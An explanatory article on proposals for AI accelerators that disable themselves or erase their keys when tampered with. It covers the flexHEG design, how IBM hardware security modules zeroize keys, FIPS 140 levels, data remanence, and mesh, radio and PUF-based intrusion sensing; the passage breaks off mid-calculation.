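# AI chips that disable themselves when tampered with, without a remote off-switch

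## What a self-disabling chip is

A self-disabling chip is a processor that stops itself from working, or erases the secrets it depends on, when its own sensors or start-up checks detect tampering. Several recent proposals would build this into AI accelerators, the processors (mostly data-centre GPUs) used to train and run AI models. The idea is older than computers. Some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when someone opened the case, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Banks now rely on hardware security modules (HSMs), hardened boxes that hold cryptographic keys and erase them if someone opens the case.

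A self-disabling chip responds to tampering by disabling itself, without a command from outside. Suppose someone takes an accelerator to a workshop with no network connection and cuts into its sealed housing. The blade breaks a fine conductor that runs back and forth inside the housing wall. A small battery-powered circuit that constantly measures the conductor's electrical resistance detects the change and erases the keys in the chip's memory. In a harsher version, the circuit also discharges a high voltage into the chip and ruins it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes all of these parts as options for accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, classes tamper-triggered disablement as still needing research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no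 working prototype.

### Firmware, keys and signatures

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and runs its parts. Several components of an accelerator have their own firmware. A cryptographic key is a secret number. Encrypted data cannot be read without the key for decrypting them. Keys also make digital signatures possible. A device uses its private key to compute a signature, which is a value it attaches to a message. Only a holder of that key could have computed the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

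In secure boot, the chip checks at start-up whether the manufacturer signed its firmware, and does not run code that fails the check. For attestation, the chip issues a signed statement about its identity and the firmware or software it runs, and a distant party checks the signature. Much of this is ordinary technology. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Google already uses such mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 accelerator has factory-fused keys, secure boot and attestation.

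Erasing keys beyond recovery is called zeroization. AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, calls for it as soon as tampering is detected. An accelerator that has lost its private key can no longer prove which device it is, so nobody has reason to trust the data it reports. It may still be able to multiply matrices, depending on the design. If the firmware is stored in encrypted form, the chip cannot start without the key. Petrie and Aarne warn against relying on this alone, because an attacker who obtains a readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it to revive every device.

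### Vaults, seals and alarms

Engineers use three terms for hardware designed to protect itself from people with physical access to it. The common definitions go back at least to *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a 2000 survey by the IBM researcher Weingart.

A tamper-resistant device, like a bank vault, uses thick steel or a hard coating to slow attackers down and force them to bring tools. But a careful attacker can replace the material afterwards, and the owner may never learn that anything was taken.

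A tamper-evident device shows signs of a break-in, such as a broken brittle seal or white paint that bleeds red when scratched, but does not prevent the break-in or respond to it. This works only if someone inspects the device, so Weingart insists on regular audits.

A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and acts at once, like a burglar alarm. In an attended building, it might sound a siren. For isolated systems that cannot count on outside help, Weingart names erasing or destroying secret data as the response. The self-disabling accelerator is a tamper-responsive device. One device can combine tamper response with other methods, as a safe-deposit vault has both steel walls and an alarm.

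An alarm costs more than a seal because it needs sensors, probably a battery, and some way to erase data or destroy the chip. The literature is divided on whether accelerators need one. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising next step where inspectors can visit occasionally, with stronger protection to follow in later chips. Petrie and Aarne say the answer depends on the purpose. Seals are enough to check what somebody did with a large number of accelerators, because nobody could break thousands of seals unnoticed. But they can't guarantee what an owner will do in the future, since the owner could break them openly and carry on computing.

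That last case seems decisive. A seal deters nobody if inspectors cannot enter the building to see that it is broken, and a government that has decided to leave an agreement does not mind evidence of tampering. The argument for an alarm that disables the chip is strongest for accelerators in such places and fairly weak for a data centre that a regulator can visit.

### Remote shutdown, expiring licences and local triggers

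Discussions of "kill switches" for chips often conflate different mechanisms. In a remote shutdown, a manufacturer or government sends the chip a command to stop after it has been sold. A chip with an expiring licence stops, or slows drastically, unless its signed permission is renewed before it lapses. CNAS proposes a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of licence-checking blocks across the chip. A local trigger responds to the device's own sensor readings or firmware checks and needs no outside command or permission.

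| | Remote shutdown | Expiring licence | Local trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The manufacturer or government that sends the command | Whoever issues the renewals | The designers, in advance, when they set sensor limits and firmware checks |
| When | At any time after the sale | At each renewal date | When a reading crosses its limit or a check fails |
| What information the decision uses | Anything the sender knows or suspects, including facts about the owner | The same, plus any usage records that the owner must submit | Readings and checks inside the device |
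| What happens if the chip is offline | The command never arrives and the chip keeps running | The chip runs until the licence lapses, then stops or slows | The response still works, as long as the sensors have power |

The bottom row shows why few serious designs rely on a stop command. The owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable form of remote off-switch is a licence that somebody can decline to renew. The chip stops working when the licence expires, and the owner can't prevent that by blocking signals.

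As the row on information shows, a local trigger can't tell a smuggled accelerator from a legal one if the housing is intact, because the sensors have no tampering to detect. An authority that learns of the smuggling could refuse to renew a licence. A local trigger therefore does little by itself to enforce export controls. It can only stop people from tampering with another mechanism that enforces them, such as a check on the chip's location.

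Even careful surveys blur this distinction. Ansari groups licence-checking blocks and the destruction of a chip upon physical intrusion together as hardware-embedded off-switches. This may be harmless when rating feasibility, since both need years of engineering. But the difference matters a great deal for who holds power over the chip, because the licence blocks continue to depend on an outside authority and the self-destruct mechanism does not.

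### The flexHEG proposal

A local trigger is one part of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a larger design from April 2025. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three reports on flexHEG. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the first, came up with the original concept. FlexHEG is meant to let companies and states prove claims about how they use AI chips to rivals who don't trust them, without revealing the details.

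The main parts of the design are the accelerator with its memory, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor, ideally with a public design, that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It has access to the data and instructions that pass through and can encrypt and sign what leaves. The secure enclosure is a barrier with sensors around both the accelerator and the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne leave its size open, so it could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack.

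A developer might promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Petrie and colleagues outline how the developer could prove it kept that promise. If three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to a model, each device's guarantee processor signs a receipt for its share. A guarantee processor then combines the receipts into one for the sum, X + Y + Z, and reduces that to a signed statement that the total was less than some limit L. The other side can check the signature to confirm that the model stayed under L, without learning the exact total or anything about how the model works. The guarantee processor can also enforce the limit by blocking any operation that would carry the total past it.

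Manufacturers could put the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own silicon, where it is hardest to interfere with. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work for such chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A replacement for the network card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of its cluster, could arrive sooner and fit existing machines, but an attacker could detach it more easily. They roughly guess that buyers wouldn't mind paying an extra 1 or 2 percent, and would accept perhaps 5 percent to satisfy a regulation.

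Dalrymple's original vision went further than the reports do. The device would check and enforce a set of rules entirely by itself and report to nobody, and the authorities would not need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot measure malicious intent and complete trust in untested tamper protection would be unjustified. They therefore expect occasional inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations. They still want the basic functions to work without outside contact.

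In a flexHEG device, the tamper alarm's detection and response circuits would be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote route to them exists. In one configuration, the guarantee processor would block the accelerator unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, which to the owner would look much like an expiring licence. An outsider could therefore block the accelerator by withholding updates, even though they could not set off the tamper alarm remotely.

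### What the tamper response protects

The alarm protects a key, a usage meter or a rule inside the housing that controls or tracks the computation. It does not evaluate the computation itself.

The developer with the FLOP limit has two obvious ways to cheat. It could open the housing, extract the private key and sign false receipts, or it could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit and run the accelerator without it. Erasing the key prevents the forgery but does little to stop an owner who only wants the computing power, so Petrie and Aarne match the response to the threat. If the threat is theft of secrets, the device should delete its data and keys, and other parties should be alerted so that nobody puts a compromised device back into use. One way to alert them is for each accelerator to send a frequent "all OK" signal whose absence prompts an investigation. If the threat is that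 the owner escapes a rule, the response must permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the part that enforces the rule.

The alarm circuit does not examine what the chip computes in either case, so an accelerator with an undamaged housing could train a forbidden model for a year without setting it off. Detecting that requires the guarantee processor or an inspector. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists anti-tamper hardware and the enforcement of limits on computing as separate research problems. The guarantee processor also cannot identify every misuse. Petrie and colleagues note that if a model searches software for security holes, the device cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

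The likely attacker depends on what the alarm protects. A bank wants its HSM to erase the keys if a thief tampers with it. An owner of accelerators might want the same protection, and Petrie and colleagues mention tamper response as a precaution against a foreign government seizing the chips, with the device wiping its memory and the data it needs to start. But when the alarm helps enforce a rule, the person tampering may well be the chip's owner, who will bear the loss if the alarm goes off by mistake.

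### The coercion question

A country that buys its accelerators abroad has good reason to ask which of these mechanisms they contain. A supplier able to switch off another country's chips could threaten to do so in a trade dispute or a war, and the threat could work without being carried out. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason and rates it as politically speculative. Petrie and colleagues accept that a licence requirement for general use amounts to a remote off-switch, but argue that a flexHEG device which only verifies claims, and enforces nothing, would give states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc could build a deliberate flaw into the licence mechanism and later use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. A local trigger leaves the supplier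 with no command to send and no renewal to withhold, provided that the trigger takes no input from outside and the chip contains no other means of shutdown. The buyer would need some way to check both conditions.

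## How hardware security modules erase their keys

Self-disabling accelerators have only been proposed, but hardware security modules have erased their own keys for decades, and IBM's engineers have published in some detail how theirs do it.

### From cipher machines to bank hardware

The earliest ways of destroying keys depended on a person acting in time. Navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard. The Russians printed cipher pads on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously, and one American wartime cipher machine came with thermite charges. Operators cleared mechanical machines by turning the settings to a meaningless value such as zero, which is the origin of the word zeroization, and some machines had a lever that did this in one movement. But surprise attacks often captured key material, according to *Tamper Resistance*, so engineers built machines that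 cleared themselves when opened.

The idea reached banks in the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla proposed a black box for managing customers' PINs. Banks doubted that ordinary operating systems could protect PINs, particularly from the banks' own employees. In the first HSMs, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches in the lid, so lifting the lid cut the power and erased the keys. This also happened when maintenance crews opened the lid to change the batteries, and bank staff would reload the keys afterwards.

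A lid switch doesn't detect someone who cuts through the side of the box. Manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches, but a maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the core, so that nobody had a legitimate reason to open it, and sealed the core in a block of hard epoxy. The best ones also surrounded the core with a barrier of fine conductors and had a circuit that could detect a break in them.

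### Inside an IBM secure coprocessor

The IBM 4758 was one of these. It went on sale in August 1997 as a plug-in computer card with its own 66 MHz processor, encryption circuits and memory, so a bank could keep keys and run whole programs inside the protected package. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999), written by two of its designers, explains how its alarm works.

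In the last step of manufacture, the card generates a pair of keys with its own random number generator. The private key never leaves the card. It is stored in a small static RAM, which holds data only while it has power, and a battery supplies that power when the card is unplugged. The card exports the public key, and a certification authority signs a certificate for it. Anyone can later have the card sign a message and use the certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine card that has not erased its keys. IBM does this in the factory because somebody might otherwise alter the card on its way to the customer.

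The sensing envelope goes around the circuit board like gift wrap. It has several layers of flexible sheet, each with a grid of conductors. The only link to the outside is a thin flat cable between the folds, since an ordinary connector would leave an opening. The designers then embed the wrapped package in a solid compound. The conductors contain no metal and closely resemble this compound, so an attacker would struggle to find them or to remove the compound without damaging them.

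A separate circuit monitors the grids for broken conductors, short circuits, changes in conductivity, and contact between two layers. Other sensors cover temperature, supply voltage and ionizing radiation. When the card has no external power, the circuit keeps running on the same battery as the key memory.

If a reading indicates tampering, the circuit connects the memory's power line to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. It also puts the memory's data, address and control lines into a state in which almost no current can flow, because current entering through them could preserve the contents. The circuit does this without the main processor, which may have stopped working and would need time to overwrite the memory. Finally, the circuit holds the rest of the card in reset so that it runs no code.

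A card that has erased its keys can no longer prove that it is genuine. Smith and Weingart looked for a way to revive cards that had erased their keys by accident, for example in cold storage or after a bungled battery change, and concluded that the problem is basically unsolvable. A determined attacker could have read and copied everything left on the card, so nobody can reliably distinguish an intact card from a careful reconstruction with altered chips. As a compromise, they designed a process that would give a revived card a new certificate with a warning attached, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it.

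The later IBM 4770 works on the same principles but distinguishes more finely between kinds of alarm. According to its security policy (IBM, 2023), the card recovers from soft tamper events but not from hard ones.

| Reading | Soft event: the card pauses | Hard event: the card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0°C or above 83°C in operation | Below −38°C or above 90°C, even in storage |
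| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Sensing envelope | None | Any penetration |

In a soft event, the card keeps its secrets and stays in reset until the reading returns to normal. In a hard event, it clears the key memory in less than a millisecond. IBM describes the card as permanently inoperative after a hard event, because its start-up code cannot finish without the erased secrets.

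Only the card's hardware can start this tamper erasure, and the application firmware plays no part in it. But the 4770's firmware can also erase the keys when an authorized administrator sends a command. A buyer who confirms that a device has a local tamper trigger therefore can't conclude that it lacks an erase command.

### One small key for everything else

A later version of the 4758 had 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory, according to IBM (2000). A bank's programs and records would not fit in that, but the card can encrypt them and store them in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, or on the host computer's disks. Then only the key has to stay in the memory that the alarm can erase.

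Suppose a card protects 100 gigabytes of records, M. It stores them only in encrypted form, as C = E(K, M), where E is an encryption function and K is a 256-bit key. To read the records, it computes M = D(K, C), where D is the matching decryption function. Erasing the 32 bytes of K makes all 100 gigabytes unreadable, even though C is still there. An attacker who tried to guess K would face 2^256 possibilities, or about 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10^51 years.

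Erasing the records themselves would be much slower. Overwriting them at one gigabyte a second would take 100 seconds, and the attacker could stop it by cutting the power. Flash memory is especially hard to erase because it must be erased a whole sector at a time, takes significantly longer than RAM, and wears out after tens of thousands of cycles. It also may not erase completely. *Tamper Resistance* reports that in 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov recovered data from flash memory that had been erased several times.

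The 4770 uses this method in layers. The private key that proves the card's identity is in flash memory, encrypted under another key in the erasable memory. The card also stores its users' keys in encrypted form on the host computer and loads them back when it needs them. A hard tamper event can therefore make keys unusable even when the alarm circuit cannot physically reach them.

Erasing the master key works only if the attacker can't get another copy. But a bank wants a backup, because without one it could lose everything encrypted under that key to a single false alarm. The 4770 can export a key in parts using Shamir's secret sharing. Any k of the parts are enough to reconstruct the key, and k − 1 parts give no information about it. When k = 2, the key corresponds to the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each part is another point on that line. Two parts determine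 the line and therefore the key, but one part is compatible with every possible key.

A bank that stores the parts of its key in different departments can load the key into a replacement card after an alarm. But sensors inside the module can't stop people from mishandling the parts. At some banks that split their master keys in a similar way, managers gave every part to the visiting engineer to save themselves trouble, and at least one engineer was dishonest.

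### Data remanence

When a memory loses power, its contents fade gradually, at a rate that depends on the temperature and on how long the memory has held them. Engineers call this persistence data remanence. It matters for any tamper-responsive device because an erasure fails if it leaves readable traces.

Static RAM loses its contents more slowly when cold. Below about −20°C, it can keep them for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can keep them for minutes. Smith and Weingart warn that at low temperatures the data can survive even when the alarm has shorted the power line to ground. Ionizing radiation can have a similar effect.

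Long storage causes a different problem, because a memory cell that has held a 1 for years tends to start up as a 1 when it next receives power. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it powered up, about 90 percent of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

Reading 90 percent of a key's bits correctly can be enough to recover the whole key. In a 56-bit key, the length used by the old Data Encryption Standard, that leaves about six wrong bits. There are roughly 37 million ways to pick up to six bits out of 56, and an ordinary computer can check that many candidates quickly. For a 256-bit key with 26 wrong bits, the number of candidates exceeds 10^35. Longer keys therefore help a great deal, but only if the memory loses a fair share of its bits.

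The 4758 has a countermeasure for each effect. If the temperature falls below a set limit, a sensor makes the card erase its keys before the memory is cold enough to retain them. Another sensor triggers erasure if it detects significant ionizing radiation. To prevent burn-in, the card's software periodically changes every stored 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0, so that no cell holds the same value for long. The 4770 actively overwrites its key memory with zeros or random values, which is more reliable than cutting the power.

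These measures have drawbacks. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, just past the limit at which the 4770 erases its keys, so shipping the card by air could permanently disable it. Remanence times also vary unpredictably between memory chips, and seem to have grown longer as the chips' features have shrunk. A product can pass a test with one make of chip and fail with the same make bought a year later, because the chip's manufacturer has no reason to care how quickly it loses data. A company making millions of accelerators would probably have to keep testing the memory it buys throughout production.

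### What Levels 3 and 4 require

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four security levels. Licensed laboratories test the modules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification programme. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in September 2019 and adopts the requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, with some refinements.

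A Level 3 module must have a strong enclosure or a hard coating that an attacker could not remove without leaving traces or risking serious damage to the module. If the enclosure has a door or removable cover, opening it must trigger zeroization. A Level 4 module must have a detection envelope around the whole module, so that cutting or drilling through any side also triggers zeroization. The maker of a Level 3 module may simply show by testing that extreme temperatures and voltages do not compromise its security, whereas a Level 4 module needs sensors and circuits that respond to them by shutting it down or erasing its keys.

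Experts could often break Level 3 devices quite easily, at least under the earlier versions of the standard. The gap between Levels 3 and 4 arose because IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three as Levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as Level 4. Many of the better commercial products fell between the two, at what the industry called Level 3.5. IBM sold the 4758 in separate Level 3 and Level 4 models.

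The Level 4 model earned the first certificate issued at that level, in November 1998. Smith, Perez and colleagues describe the effort in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. Ross Anderson and his students put a lot of work into attacking the model between 2000 and 2005. They never found a way through its hardware, but they did find flaws in the commands its banking software accepted, which could make the card leak PINs or keys without setting off an alarm. Level 4 certification is therefore good evidence that the envelope is secure, but weaker evidence about the security of everything that passes through the cable. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures on sale, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

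### Which modules hold Level 4 now

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with Level 4 certificates, made by IBM and Private Machines. IBM's were certified under the older FIPS 140-2, and NIST planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026. NIST has since moved the certificates for two of IBM's cards, the 4767 (*Certificate #3164*) and the 4769 (*Certificate #4079*). The 4770's certificate listed the same expiry date (*Certificate #4558*, 2023).

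IBM is seeking new certificates for the 4770, and two versions of the card were still under review for FIPS 140-3 on NIST's *Modules In Process List* on 30 November 2026. Private Machines is on neither that list nor NIST's *IUT List* of modules still at the testing laboratories, although NIST withholds ten entries across the two. Other manufacturers have obtained FIPS 140-3 certificates at Level 3, including Utimaco (2026) for a general-purpose HSM and Yubico for its much smaller YubiHSM 2. It is unclear whether any module has an active Level 4 certificate.

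The lapse does not change the cards themselves. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that historical modules keep running, but that US federal agencies should not include them in new purchases. For accelerators, the lapse matters less than the fact that very few companies have achieved Level 4 protection. A government that required it for AI chips would be asking for something those companies achieved on cards that give off far less heat than an accelerator, which can produce up to 1,200 watts per chip.

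### What is left after the keys are gone

An HSM and an accelerator differ most in how much they are worth without their keys. If a thief opened a 4758, set off the alarm, and then replaced the flash memory with chips containing their own software, the card might well start again. The thief would then have a 66 MHz computer, but the bank's keys would still be gone, which is all the bank needs from the alarm.

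The same work on an accelerator could leave it still able to multiply matrices at full speed, which is all an owner trying to escape a limit on computation wants.

After an alarm, a bank can load a backup of its master key into a new card and resume work. Standard HSM design assumes that the owner is entitled to do this. An accelerator that enforces a rule against its owner could not allow it, because the owner may have set off the alarm.

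## Detecting physical intrusion around an AI accelerator

An accelerator's tamper alarm, like the one in a hardware security module (HSM), would have to turn a cut, a drill hole or an opened cover into an electrical change that a small circuit can measure. But an accelerator gives off far more heat than an HSM and exchanges far more data with the machines around it, so its barrier needs much larger openings. The accelerator may also face a more determined attacker.

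### Meshes and other sensors

A mesh is a fine conductor that zigzags through the wall of an enclosure, its runs so close together that a tool can hardly get through without touching one. Petrie and Aarne describe monitoring a mesh around an accelerator by measuring either its resistance or its capacitance.

The conductor's resistance is proportional to its length. Suppose it measures 10,000 ohms. If a blade cuts the conductor, no current flows and the resistance becomes practically infinite. If a metal drill bit connects two neighbouring runs, the current skips the stretch between them. When that stretch is a tenth of the total length, the reading falls to about 9,000 ohms. The circuit raises the alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range, say 9,800 to 10,200 ohms. The range allows for changes in resistance with temperature and age.

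Capacitance is the amount of charge that two conductors hold for each volt between them. For two flat conductors, C = εA/d, where A is the area over which they overlap, d is the distance between them, and ε depends on the material in the gap. A tool that presses the conductors 10 percent closer together raises the capacitance by about 11 percent, even if it breaks nothing. Scraping away the material in the gap also changes the capacitance, because it changes ε.

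Other sensors detect tampering that may leave the mesh intact. A light sensor produces a current when light falls on it, so its reading should stay near zero in a sealed, opaque housing until someone makes an opening. A temperature sensor contains a part whose resistance or voltage varies with temperature. A voltage monitor compares the supply voltage with a fixed reference to detect brief dips and spikes that could make a processor malfunction. A radiation detector measures the charge that ionizing radiation frees in a semiconductor. Petrie and Aarne would also include sensors for lasers and for the rate of temperature change.

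The temperature sensors may be the hardest to adapt. *Tamper Resistance* reports that even in HSMs, temperature causes more trouble for alarms than vibration, power disturbances or electromagnetic interference. An accelerator also heats and cools whenever its workload changes, so a temperature limit that suits an encryption card could trigger the alarm at the start of a training run.

### Radio sensing inside a metal case

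A mesh is awkward to wrap around something as large as a server, and opening the mesh permanently breaks it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tried radio waves instead. They put a transmitting antenna and a receiving antenna inside a closed metal case. The waves bounce off the walls, circuit boards and cables and reach the receiver by many paths. An object that enters the case disturbs some of those paths, which changes the strength of the received signal at some frequencies.

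The system takes a reference reading while the case is intact and compares later readings with it. Let b be the signal strength at one frequency in the reference and a the strength at the same frequency now. The difference between them is

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

If nothing has changed, d is 0. If the signal has doubled in strength, d is 1/5, and if one value is much larger than the other, d approaches 1. The signal is far weaker at some frequencies than at others, so without the division by a² + b², changes at the strong frequencies would hide changes at the weak ones. The system averages d over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

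The team began with an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm. A robot lowered medical needles through a grid of holes in the lid. A needle 0.3 mm thick had to go in about 10 mm before the readings changed noticeably, and beyond that the change grew roughly in proportion to the depth. The system could reliably detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside.

A working Dell server was a harder test because its fans and changing temperature also affect the radio signal. The team first took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. For ten days, the robot then inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm while the server alternated between idling and full load. The team describes the detection as reliable over the whole period, although normal and tampered readings overlapped slightly at a few points. The team ran this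 long test on 117 of the 170 holes that a needle could use, and nearly all the others were in a region that would have needed more antennas to cover well.

The system averaged ten readings of about a quarter of a second each, so a measurement took roughly 2.5 seconds. That may be fast enough to detect someone removing a cover, but it is slow compared with the IBM 4770, which clears its keys in under a millisecond once its circuit detects a breach. Like a mesh, the radio needs battery power to keep working when the server is unplugged.

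Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues tested a refinement in a desktop computer with 250 holes in its lid (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). Using 7 GHz of radio spectrum, the system detected every insertion of a 0.3 mm needle to a depth of 20 mm. But regulators may not allow a device to use that much spectrum, and with a band only 20 MHz wide, the system missed 77 percent of insertions in one test.

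To improve on this, the team added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings. Changing the settings changes how waves travel through the case. A program can therefore search for a combination that makes the signal sensitive to needles, or one that cancels the effect of a spinning fan. The team measured how much the second kind of tuning helped in a 20 MHz band:

| Fan and threshold | Reflectors | False alarms | Missed needles |
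|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | Random settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, threshold unchanged | Random settings | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised | Random settings | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, threshold unchanged | Tuned | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, threshold reset | Tuned | 0% | 23% |

Without tuning, the alarm was nearly useless with the fan running, because it either went off most of the time when nobody was tampering or missed three out of four needles. Tuning restored roughly the performance the system had with the fan off.

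Even the tuned system is far too unreliable to control a self-destruct circuit. A false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent per reading, at one reading a minute, would mean about 35 false alarms a day. The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because the team set each of those thresholds at the highest value it had measured without a needle. A few hundred readings are also weak evidence about a device that would take millions. With a miss rate of 20 percent, an attacker who needs only one hole has a one-in-five chance of escaping notice.

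Both teams drilled the holes in advance, used only metal needles and kept the measuring instrument outside the case. Neither test involved an AI accelerator. The results support the physical principle, but the fan tests suggest that the strong airflow or pumped coolant around accelerators could be a serious problem. Radio sensing is still attractive for large enclosures because a few antennas can cover a complicated space, technicians can add them to existing machines, and the owner can take a new reference reading after opening the case. Staat and colleagues also got satisfactory, though less accurate, results from radio chips costing less than $5 each.

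### Making a key from the enclosure

The sensors described so far detect damage and then trigger a response. With a physically unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure, damage to the wall destroys the key directly. Manufacturing makes each enclosure's mesh slightly different, and a circuit can turn those differences into the secret key each time the device starts.

A simple version might measure the capacitance at 256 pairs of points in the wall. For each pair, the circuit records a 1 if the first point has the higher capacitance and a 0 if the second does, which gives a 256-bit key. Some pairs are nearly equal, so their bits will occasionally flip, and a practical design also needs error correction. Drilling through the wall must change more bits than the error correction can repair. The circuit then computes a wrong key, and the data encrypted under the right one stay unreadable. Shaygan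 Tabar and colleagues cite a protective cover for circuit boards by Immler and colleagues that produces an encryption key in this way.

The enclosure's main advantage over an HSM's envelope is that it needs no battery. The key does not exist while the power is off, and an intruder who breaks the wall destroys the only means of producing it.

The weakness appears when the device is running. The key is already in use, and Petrie and Aarne say that checking the wall again may take several seconds, while active sensing takes closer to milliseconds. The key and the measurements behind it also pass through ordinary circuits, where a skilled attacker might read them. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those circuits where nobody could reach them without first destroying the PUF. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, which reduces how often the device has to expose any one measurement, but this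 is only a partial solution because stored data need the same key every time.

Damaging a PUF, like erasing a stored key, does not stop a chip that can run without the key. Combining a PUF with active sensors therefore seems more useful than using either alone, because the PUF protects the device in storage and transit, and the sensors protect it in operation. But even with a PUF, a device that must destroy its own circuits when unplugged would still need a battery to supply the energy.

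### Chip, board, tray or rack

The size of the barrier matters a great deal in a rack like Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell accelerators, with two on each circuit board and two boards in each tray. An Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Heat from the accelerators | Rough time between hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 6.5 years |
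| Board | 2 | 2.4 kW | 3.3 years |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 20 months |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 33 days |

The fault column is an estimate based on a training run that Petrie and Aarne cite. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Applying that percentage to all 466 gives about 363 faults, or one per accelerator every 2,400 days. This probably overstates how often someone would have to open an enclosure, since not every fault requires replacing a part. If only a tenth of them did, a sealed rack would still need opening about once a year.

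One remedy is to install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in Nvidia's NVL72, where accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid of AI chips (TPUs), where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

A barrier around a single chip has the smallest surface to protect. The manufacturer could add it early in production, so there would be less opportunity to tamper with unprotected chips on their way to a data centre. Anyone trying to alter the logic inside would probably need advanced laboratory equipment. But the manufacturer would have to design the barrier for that particular chip. A barrier around a tray or rack could follow standard dimensions, so it would be quicker to develop and easier to fit to existing machines. However, it would have a larger surface where an attacker might find a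 flaw, and an attacker who got through would reach every accelerator inside.

The boundary also determines how much data the device must encrypt, because anything that crosses the barrier is exposed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over its fast NVLink connections, so encrypting that traffic would take

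900 × 10⁹ × 75 = 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second

or about 3 percent of the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵. If the memory were outside the barrier, encrypting its traffic of 3,000 gigabytes a second would take about 11 percent. With a whole rack inside, the NVLink traffic could stay unencrypted, and the slower connection to the rest of the data centre would take only about 0.5 percent. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs.

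In a larger enclosure, Petrie and colleagues would let one guarantee processor manage several AI chips.

Some data centres may enclose their racks to contain radio emissions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, calls for shielded enclosures around the racks that process the protected models. The shielding does not detect a break-in, but it would provide the metal walls that radio sensing needs, so a rack built to this standard might be a reasonable place to try radio sensing.

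If cost doesn't matter, the best compromise is probably an enclosure around the whole tray with a closely fitted barrier around each chip inside. The enclosure would make it harder to bring tools near the chips, and breaching one chip's barrier would not expose the others. For a first product, the tray enclosure alone seems more realistic.

### Getting the heat out

An AI accelerator can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which any barrier around it must let out. Designers can put the barrier between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, or enclose both the chip and the plate. Petrie and Aarne note that in the first arrangement, the barrier must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

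A short calculation shows how well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

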